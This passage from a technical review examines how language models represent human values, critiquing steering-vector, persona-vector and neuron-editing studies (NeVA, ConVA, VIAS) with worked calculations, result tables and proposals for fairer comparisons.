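Researchers use the same method for character traits. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes persona vectors as an extension of CAA.

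*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures a trait by averaging the layer-20 activations over a response and taking the dot product with a persona vector. It changes the trait by adding a multiple of the same vector at that layer. It also records the model's decisions, such as how much money the model shares in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum. These decisions are a more independent test than a language model's ratings of the trait, because the procedure that creates persona vectors already relies on such ratings.

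Han and colleagues compared their vectors with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. The intrinsic benevolence vector had a cosine of 0.31 with the altruism vector, and the intrinsic power vector only 0.03, as one would expect. But the prompted power vector had a cosine of 0.23 with the altruism vector. Wanting control over others doesn't make anyone more altruistic, so the overlap is probably there because both vectors came from prompts that told the model how to behave. Persona vectors may therefore contain the same compliance component as prompted value vectors.

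Trait vectors steer some traits more easily than others. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits in conflict with safety training, such as being self-interested, strongly resisted steering even at high strengths. Similarly, when Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted a model's advice to users' value profiles in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, alignment with users improved least for the self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement. A model may represent such a value clearly and still be hard to push towards it, so a weak steering effect is poor evidence that a value has no direction.

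How well a steering vector works can also depend heavily on the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) extracted 36 vectors from prompts that elicit a particular style and applied them to writing summaries and emails. The traits appeared much less strongly in these tasks than in the original setting. Researchers should therefore test a value vector on tasks very different from those used to extract it.

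### Do the directions form Schwartz's circle?

If value vectors capture what values mean, vectors for compatible values should point in similar directions and vectors for conflicting values in opposite ones. Han and colleagues tested this with the direction that each value's intrinsic and prompted vectors have most in common. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions in which a set of points varies most. In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten directions. The figure would be 22% if the ten directions were at right angles to one another, so the value directions lie fairly close to a plane.

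Values can lie close to a plane without being in the right order around a circle. To check the order, Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the directions to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible, and measured the fit from 0 to 1. For the ten values in Qwen2.5-7B, the fit was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions. In the other two models it was 0.24 and 0.25, almost the same as for random directions. The four higher-order groups fitted better, with 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B compared with 0.56 for random directions. The model seems to reflect the broad groups, but there is little evidence that it reflects the full circle of ten values.

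*Steering Geometry* offers a larger test, with a 20-value version of the theory. Its dataset has about 26,000 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that supports the value and a neutral answer. Most of the supporting answers come from arguments that people wrote, while a language model wrote the neutral ones. For each value, the researchers used 200 items to compute a vector with each of seven steering methods. They subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosines between all 190 pairs. The circle places neighbouring values 18 degrees apart, so two values that are $k$ steps apart should have a similarity of

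$$\cos(18^\circ \times k),$$

which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. A rank correlation shows how well the order of the measured cosines matches this prediction.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the base model (before instruction tuning) chose the supporting answer over the neutral one.

| Method | Accuracy gain | Correlation, base model | Correlation, paraphrased text | Correlation, instruction-tuned model |
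|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 11.7 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SAS | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| ODESteer | 9.7 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| SphericalSteer | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| OPT | 9.6 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| COLD-Steer | 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Raw activations, no steering | – | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The first four methods derive their vectors from how activations differ between the two kinds of answer. CAA takes the difference in means, and SAS uses sparse autoencoder features. OPT and BiPO instead train a vector to make the model prefer the supporting answer, while COLD-Steer approximates the effect of a training step with that goal. OPT steered about as well as SAS, but its vectors showed almost no sign of the circle.

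The pattern is less consistent in Llama-3.1-8B. CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer raised accuracy by 18 to 20 points, while the three behaviour-based methods raised it by only 6 to 7.5. Methods with better geometry mostly steered better. The exception is ODESteer, which gained less than COLD-Steer (6.6 points versus 7.5) despite having a higher correlation (0.31 versus −0.04).

A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. *Steering Geometry* reports a p-value below $10^{-13}$, but this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, even though they come from only 20 vectors.

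In the paraphrase check, a language model rewrote every question and both answers, and the researchers extracted all the vectors again. The correlations for CAA and SAS hardly changed or fell slightly, so particular wording doesn't explain them. Human and machine-written answers went through the same rewriting, which should also reduce differences in style. But paraphrasing keeps the subject matter, so part of the circle could still arise if arguments about neighbouring values tend to cover similar topics.

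Instruction tuning weakened the correlation for every method that had shown a clear one. This might help explain why Han and colleagues found such a poor fit for the ten values, since all their main models were instruction-tuned. It also matters for value-neuron research more generally, because most of it studies chat models.

### Control does not prove representation

A vector can change the answers without representing the value because many different vectors have the same effect. Let $s$ be the model's value score and $g$ its gradient, which describes how $s$ responds to small changes in $h$. A small edit then changes the score by

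$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot v).$$

Any vector $u$ at right angles to $g$ can be added to $v$ without changing this result. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to $g$. If $v$ has length 1, and $u$ has length 2 and is also at right angles to $v$, then $v + u$ has the same effect on the score as $v$, but its cosine similarity with $v$ is only 0.45. A training method that rewards only the right answer rewards both vectors equally.

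Using large edits or measuring many behaviours at once narrows the choice of vectors. Even so, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for five traits in two models, adding components at right angles to a steering vector gave new vectors with much the same effect on behaviour. The paper concludes that steering works, but that its success doesn't show that a vector represents a particular concept.

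The same reasoning applies to neurons and dictionary features, because editing either one also adds a vector to the residual stream. Even if the edit changes the answers, the model may never produce that vector by itself.

Evidence about representation has to come from elsewhere. The circular arrangement of the vectors provides some, because there is no particular reason to expect a vector trained only to change answers about tradition to end up opposite the vector for self-direction. But this evidence is indirect, and the data used to extract the vectors can also influence their geometry.

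### What a direction can mix together or miss

A difference in means contains every difference between the two sets of text. In the model of superposition from earlier, where $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$, it equals

$$v = \sum_j \Delta f_j\, w_j,$$

where $\Delta f_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average strength. If traditional texts in the dataset are also more formal, the tradition vector contains some formality, and steering with it will make the model's answers more formal. The result of an experiment therefore depends partly on how carefully the researchers matched their texts.

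Correlated values are harder to separate. Suppose achievement and power have directions at right angles in the model. The texts chosen for achievement raise the achievement feature by 1 and the power feature by 0.6, because ambitious people often want both. The texts chosen for power do the reverse. The two vectors are then

$$v_A = w_A + 0.6\,w_P, \qquad v_P = 0.6\,w_A + w_P,$$

and their cosine is $1.2/1.36 \approx 0.88$. A researcher would find that achievement and power are neighbours, as Schwartz predicts, even though the model represents them as unrelated. The similarity would have come entirely from the texts.

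Overlapping labels could account for part of the circle in *Steering Geometry*, because many of its source arguments carry more than one value label. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half the items had only one label, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. The correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and they suggest that the change in the sample was partly responsible. But the raw activations are averages over the same texts, so overlapping labels would have inflated their correlation too. A sample with only single-label items would be a better test.

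The vector can also depend on choices that have little to do with the value. When Han and colleagues used only the first five tokens of each response instead of all of them, the intrinsic vectors for Qwen2.5-7B still worked fairly well, but those for Llama-3.1-8B no longer raised the scores. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of phrasing the extraction prompts and found that the resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well on average. A researcher who reports "the tradition direction" has therefore usually found one of several possible directions.

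A single direction may also miss a value that the model doesn't represent linearly. Suppose half the traditional texts express reverence for a custom and half express anger at its loss, and the model represents the two halves at equal distances from neutral text in opposite directions. The difference in means between traditional and neutral text is then zero. A linear probe would also fail, although a simple nonlinear classifier could identify both kinds of traditional text.

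Braun found signs of this problem across 36 sets of questions about models' behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the resulting vector. Braun suggests that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Researchers can calculate both measures from the same data used to extract the vector, so they could report them for every value before steering.

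The same approach would help show whether a value has one direction or many. If a model represented tradition with 30 orthogonal vectors of equal length, one for each topic, their average would have a cosine of only 0.18 with each of them. Adding enough of this average vector might still raise the average score. Extracting a separate vector for each topic and comparing them would distinguish this case from one in which the topics share a direction.

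## Comparing the three units on the same value

Most studies of values examine only one kind of unit, and each uses its own models and measures. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, published in February 2026, makes the most direct claim that neurons work better than directions. It compares a neuron-editing method, NeVA, with a direction method, ConVA, on Schwartz's ten values, and concludes that NeVA changes the target value more and disturbs other values less.

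### Two methods, one kind of probe

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced ConVA in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. For each value, they had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of short texts. In one text people act on the value, and in the other they act against it, while the setting and sentence structure stay as similar as possible. When they skipped this matching, words such as "digital" and "financial" were common in the texts where people act on security and rare in the texts where they act against it, so a probe could have learned the topic instead of the value.

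Jin and colleagues trained a linear probe on these texts at each layer. ConVA then adds just enough of the probe's direction to raise the probe's probability to a threshold $P_0$:

$$h \to h + \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot h + b)}{\|w\|}$$

If the probe gives 50% and the threshold is 97%, the numerator is about 3.5. If the probe gives more than 97%, ConVA does not change the vector. On Llama-2-7b-chat, three human raters judged that 79% to 87% of ConVA's answers favoured the target value, compared with 47% to 52% for CAA.

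NeVA trains its probes on the same pairs of texts but uses them to choose neurons. It computes the cosine $s_k$ between each neuron's output direction and the probe's direction, then usually keeps the 3% of neurons in each layer with the largest absolute cosines. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that means 430 neurons in each of 16 middle layers, or about 6,900 in total. It edits their activations with the rule

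$$\tilde{m}_k = m_k\,\bigl(1 + \text{sign}(m_k)\,\text{sign}(s_k)\,\beta\bigr).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a neuron's activation is multiplied by 1.9 if its current output points towards the value and by 0.1 if its output points away.

The test used 100 questions per value, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer favoured the value. For achievement, the success rate was 6% in the unedited model, 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. NeVA had the highest rate for all ten values, and at least 97% of its answers were fluent. Applying the same edit to the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the rates close to those of the unedited model.

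*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* also measures value leakage, which occurs when steering towards one value raises another. Let $\Delta_{i \to j}$ be the change in value $j$'s success rate when the target is value $i$. The normalised leakage is

$$\frac{\max(\Delta_{i \to j},\, 0)}{\Delta_{j \to j}},$$

where $\Delta_{j \to j}$ is the gain in value $j$ when $j$ itself is the target. Averaged over all 90 pairs of different values, leakage was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA.

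### What the editing rule does with random neurons

NeVA's editing rule changes a neuron's contribution to the residual stream by $\beta\,|m_k|\,\text{sign}(s_k)\,w_{\text{out},k}$. The part of this change along the probe's direction is

$$\beta\,|m_k|\,|s_k|\,\|w_{\text{out},k}\|,$$

which is never negative. Every edited neuron therefore pushes the stream along the probe's direction, regardless of what makes the neuron fire.

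To see how strong this push could be without any real value neurons, suppose that the output directions are random and have length 1. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosines with the probe's direction have a standard deviation of $1/64 \approx 0.0156$. The top 3% have absolute cosines above about 0.034, with an average of 0.0395. If every activation has size $a$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the edit to one layer adds up to

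$$430 \times 0.9a \times 0.0395 \approx 15a \text{ along the probe's direction}$$

and

$$\sqrt{430} \times 0.9a \approx 19a \text{ sideways.}$$

The combined edit has a cosine of 0.63 with the probe's direction, although about 99.8% of each neuron's output, by squared length, is perpendicular to that direction. If the probes in all 16 layers pointed the same way and later layers left the edits unchanged, the total would be about 244a along that direction and 75a perpendicular to it.

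Real output directions aren't random, and real activations vary widely. If only a tenth of the selected neurons were active at size $a$ and the rest were silent, the push in one layer would be 1.5a along the probe's direction and 5.9a sideways. Over 16 layers, both would come to about 24a. The calculation also doesn't establish how large a push must be to change an answer, but it does show that NeVA's method could produce a consistent push towards a value even if no neuron had a special connection to that value.

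The same assumptions give a calculated push for each setting in which NeVA has a reported success rate for achievement.

| Neurons edited per layer | $\beta$ | Calculated push per layer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 5.8a | 33% |
| 3% | 0.5 | 8.5a | 26% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 10.2a | 36% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 10.8a | 47% |
| 3% | 0.7 | 11.9a | 47% |
| 3% | 0.8 | 13.6a | 49% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 15.3a | 52% |
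| 3% | 1.0 | 17.0a | 61% |
| 4% | 0.9 | 19.5a | 63% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 23.6a | 64% |

Under almost any explanation, success should rise with more neurons or stronger edits, so the comparison between the two kinds of change is more informative. Editing 4% of neurons at $\beta = 0.9$ had about the same effect as editing 3% at $\beta = 1$, as expected from their similar pushes. The first row doesn't fit this pattern, but each rate comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of up to 5 points.

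The random-neuron control doesn't rule out this explanation. Random neurons have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0125 with the probe, so the same rule would give a push of only 4.8a, less than a third of the 15a from the selected neurons. The control therefore shows that alignment with the probe matters, but not that the aligned neurons store the value.

Still, if 5.8a was enough for a 33% success rate, 4.8a from random neurons should have had some effect. The most likely reason it didn't is that the top-ranked neurons line up with the probe more closely than random directions would. That would be a real property of the model and would count in NeVA's favour. But like Han and colleagues' method, NeVA selects neurons only by what they add when they fire, so the activity of the selected neurons may carry no information about achievement.

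### How strength affects the leakage score

The leakage measure tends to favour the stronger method. Suppose steering towards power raises the success rate for achievement by 10 points under both methods. ConVA's own gain for achievement is 22 points, so its leakage is $10/22 \approx 0.45$. NeVA's gain is 46 points, so its leakage is only $10/46 \approx 0.22$ for the same 10-point rise.

If the gains for achievement were typical of all ten values, the reported averages would correspond to leakage of 14.8 points for ConVA and 18.5 for NeVA, so NeVA would disturb other values more in absolute terms. But the gains vary by value. ConVA barely raised some values, such as power and conformity, and dividing a small leak by a very small gain can produce a large ratio.

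Dividing by the gain is reasonable if leakage grows in proportion to it. Each method's ratio would then be the same at any strength, and NeVA's lower ratio would reflect a real advantage. The ratio is misleading if some of the leakage is unrelated to the target value, which the questions make plausible. In all ten sample questions for achievement that Jin and colleagues print, "yes" is the answer that favours achievement. NeVA's judge also had to fail any answer that promised to weigh the pros and cons. An edit that made the model more decisive or agreeable could raise scores on several values at once.

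The comparison may also have used a weak version of ConVA. Jin and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model and value. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* uses the same ten thresholds for three models, and they are nearly identical to those Jin and colleagues chose for Llama-2-7b-chat. In that paper's tests, CAA raised values more consistently than ConVA, whereas the human raters had found ConVA far more successful.

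The effect on general ability supports the same conclusion. ConVA normally has a gate, a classifier that switches it off for prompts unrelated to the value. Without the gate, accuracy in Jin and colleagues' test on four MMLU subjects fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. ConVA also ran without its gate in the comparison with NeVA, but it lowered the MMLU score by only 1.6 points on Llama-3-8B and slightly raised it on Llama-2-13B. The two tests used different models and questions, but ConVA was probably making much smaller changes in the comparison with NeVA.

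NeVA's success rate for achievement was 33% when it edited 1% of neurons and 26% at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 28% for ConVA. Measuring leakage at those settings would have made the comparison fairer by showing which method disturbs other values more for a similar effect on achievement.

Other results favour NeVA. With NeVA, most of the leakage that a higher-order group received came from steering another value in the same group, while ConVA's leakage was spread more widely. This measure divides each group's leakage by its total, so differences in overall steering strength matter less. Both methods reduced the MMLU score on Llama-3-8B by 1.6 points, but NeVA changed values much more. NeVA is clearly an effective steering method, but its advantage in specificity remains unproven.

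### Isolating one value in a direction

*VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tried to make value directions more specific by changing the texts used to derive them. The researchers studied 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in scenarios that usually involve several of them. When they contrasted answers that followed all the relevant values with answers that violated them all, the vectors for different values had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94, so they had mostly captured general compliance.

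VIAS, published in November 2026, instead compares two answers to the same scenario. One answer's prompt lists all the relevant values, and the other's leaves one out. Mittal and colleagues kept a pair only if a judge found that the first answer complied with the omitted value and the second did not. Both answers also had to comply with at least half of the other values. The vector for the omitted value is the difference in average activations between the two sets of answers.

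This reduced the average absolute cosine between vectors to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. To test whether the vectors also controlled each value separately, Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in the target value by the average absolute change in the others. A ratio above 1 would mean the target improved by more than the other values changed. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi, so in Qwen and Mistral, steering towards a value reduced compliance with it on average.

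The test had only 16 scenarios per value, so one changed verdict could move a value's score by 6 points. Using absolute changes also counts random variation as a side effect, which pulls the ratio towards zero. The models already complied with 87% to 88% of the relevant values in the main test set, so they may have had little room to improve.

The low cosines could also be partly due to noise. Only 384 pairs passed the checks for Qwen, an average of 18 per value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noisy averages of so few pairs could point in unrelated directions even if the model didn't separate the values at all. Researchers could check this by computing two vectors for the same value, each from half of its pairs, and comparing them.

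The problem also occurs outside VIAS. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model towards five traits, including autonomy and deference. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering towards one trait affected behaviour related to others. Vectors nearly at right angles can therefore have overlapping effects, and so could sets of neurons that share no members.

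VIAS was more useful when combined with a prompt that listed the relevant values. Adding VIAS to this prompt raised the share of scenarios in which the answer followed every relevant value from 67.4% to 69.6% in Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral, and from 60.5% to 72.6% in Phi. The gains in Qwen and Mistral were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares all three units on the same value. *Steering Geometry* tests directions and a sparse-autoencoder method on the same data, but not neurons. A fair comparison would select neurons, dictionary features and directions using the same texts, then run the same tests on them in the following order.

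**Equal effect on the target.** Researchers should spend the same effort tuning each method, using questions that are not in the final test. They should then set each method's strength so that all the methods raise the target by the same amount, such as 20 points.

A ratio of intended effects to side effects can't replace this step, because it can be high even when the intended effect is small. This happened with one method's results on bias in *SteeringSafety* (2025), which compares steering methods on safety-related behaviours. Researchers should also test more than one method per unit. In the same study, two direction methods targeted the same kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B but had opposite effects on a second kind, which one method reduced and the other worsened. Results also depend on which units are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen greatly improved feature steering by selecting and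 labelling features better.

**Effects on other values.** The results should show how many points each of the other nine values rises or falls, using some questions where "yes" favours the value and others where "no" does. Some values are easy to raise whatever the target. If steering towards any value raises benevolence by about 8 points, an 8-point rise after steering towards achievement is not specific to achievement. *Steering Geometry* corrects for this by subtracting the average effect of steering towards each value and the average change in each measured value, which leaves the effect specific to each pair.

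**Unrelated abilities.** *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that feature steering changed behaviour somewhat more than prompting did, but lowered accuracy by 19.9 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13.5 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Prompting did not lower accuracy. Some side effects of steering may be predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) forecast them from simple statistics about each feature, but the useful statistics varied between models and dictionaries, so researchers still need to measure the side effects directly.

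Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, suggest a way to compare the cost of different edits. They measure how much an edit changes the model's probabilities for continuations of general-purpose text. Their method then scales each neuron's activation by

$$1 + c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda},$$

where $g_j$ estimates how much increasing the neuron's activation helps the target behaviour, $F_j$ estimates how much changing it disturbs general text, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $c$ sets the overall size of the edit. If two neurons help equally but one has four times the denominator, CANS changes it only a quarter as much. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the usual loss of ability to polysemantic neurons, and this formula limits how much the edit relies on them.

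In Qwen3-4B, CANS cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety benchmark from 15.5% to 1.75%, while average general ability fell by 1.11 points. CANS hasn't been tested on values, but researchers could give neurons, features and directions the same limit on how much they may change general text. They should also use a gate with all three or with none.

Fluency needs a careful check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common repetition tests missed the problem in some steered text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A judge that checks only for grammatical mistakes, as in the NeVA study, could miss it too.

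The same edits should also change the model's answers to reworded questionnaires, translations and open-ended dilemmas. A useful variation is to prompt the model to play someone who rejects the value. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA raised the target value about as much with such a prompt as without one.

Researchers should select the units again from new texts and repeat the test. Two random sets of 430 neurons from the same layer would share about 13, so two sets of value neurons should share many more. For features, researchers should also train a new dictionary, since many features don't recur between training runs. Directions can be unstable too. When Jin and colleagues used only 80% of their training texts for Qwen2.5-14B, ConVA's success rate fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power.

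A random direction that changes the residual stream by the same amount can serve as a control for all three units. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions also have side effects, reducing the variety of vocabulary by about a third at the strength they used. The comparison therefore tests whether the chosen units change the target value more than random directions do, and whether they cause different side effects.

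For NeVA, researchers should also split the edit into a part along the probe's direction and a part perpendicular to it, then apply each alone. If the part along the probe's direction produces the whole effect, the neurons are just one way of moving activations in that direction. If the full edit works better or causes fewer side effects than that part alone, the choice of neurons contributes something the probe's direction doesn't.

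**Coverage.** In the final step, the coverage test, researchers remove the units instead of strengthening them. For a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, they can remove everything that lies along it:

$$h \to h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

Removing 6,900 neurons is a much larger change than removing one direction, so each removal needs a random control of the same size.

### The units and the four claims

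The existing evidence covers these tests unevenly. In the table, "untested" means that none of the value studies has run the relevant test.

| Claim | Neurons | Dictionary features | Value directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Weak for single neurons chosen by ValueLocate; untested for sets | Untested against random dictionaries | Good: probes detect values accurately |
| Effect | Good: ValueLocate and NeVA both raise target values | Moderate: features change questionnaire scores, but often inconsistently | Good: several methods work across models and languages |
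| Specificity | Partial: NeVA's leakage is mostly between related values; untested at equal strength | Mixed: one feature often changes several values; untested at equal strength | Mixed: prompted vectors include general compliance, and VIAS did not give separate control |
| Coverage | Untested | Untested | Removal untested; other directions can also raise the same value |
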